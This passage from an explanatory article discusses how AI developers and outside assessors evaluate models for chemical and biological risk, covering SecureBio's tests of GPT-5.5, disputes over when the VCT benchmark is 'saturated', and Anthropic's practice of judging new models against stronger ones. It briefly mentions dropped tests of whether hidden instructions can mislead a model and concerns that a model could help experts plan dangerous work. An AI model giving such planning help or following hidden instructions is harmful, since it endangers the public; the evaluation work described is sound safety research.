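Outside assessors also combine different kinds of evidence. SecureBio gave the more recent pre-release version of GPT-5.5 four question tests, and the model scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken that test. The other three tests are text-only, including one on molecular biology that covers methods such as Western blotting. SecureBio also gave the model tasks that required software, and its biologists questioned the model at length. Its main remaining concern was that the model could help experts with sophisticated planning. SecureBio based this concern on the model's reasoning, its blind spots about dual-use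 topics and uncertainty about its safeguards, none of which depends on reading a gel.

### When a test stops separating models

Developers use the word "saturated" for two different situations. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 because the models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg considered this a mistake, since the highest score at the time was only 43.8%.

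The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. Once models outscore the experts, the test can no longer be used to show that they add little risk, even if they still get most questions wrong. The VCT can still rank models, since their reported scores in 2026 ranged from 48% to 67%.

Ranking has become more important because Anthropic now often judges a new model by comparing it with a stronger one. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not exceed the capabilities of its most capable model. It assessed Claude Sonnet 5 similarly in June, saying that the model gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, though it stated uncertainty about this. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed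 that of Claude Mythos 5, and kept the protections it used for Opus 4.8.

This kind of comparison only works if the tests have enough hard questions to separate strong models. Suppose the older model and the new one both answer 90% of VCT questions correctly. The new one might be much better at harder problems, but the test has too few of them to show it.

Developers have already met this problem in other areas. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic's tests of AI research ability could no longer rule out the company's next risk category, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a staff survey instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older tests of whether hidden instructions can mislead a model, on which recent models had nearly perfect scores.

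SecureBio has added harder biology questions. Its World Class Bio test covers knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it. The test uses no images, so SecureBio's newer tests can still distinguish models by their knowledge of biology but can't show whether a model has become better at reading a student's gel.
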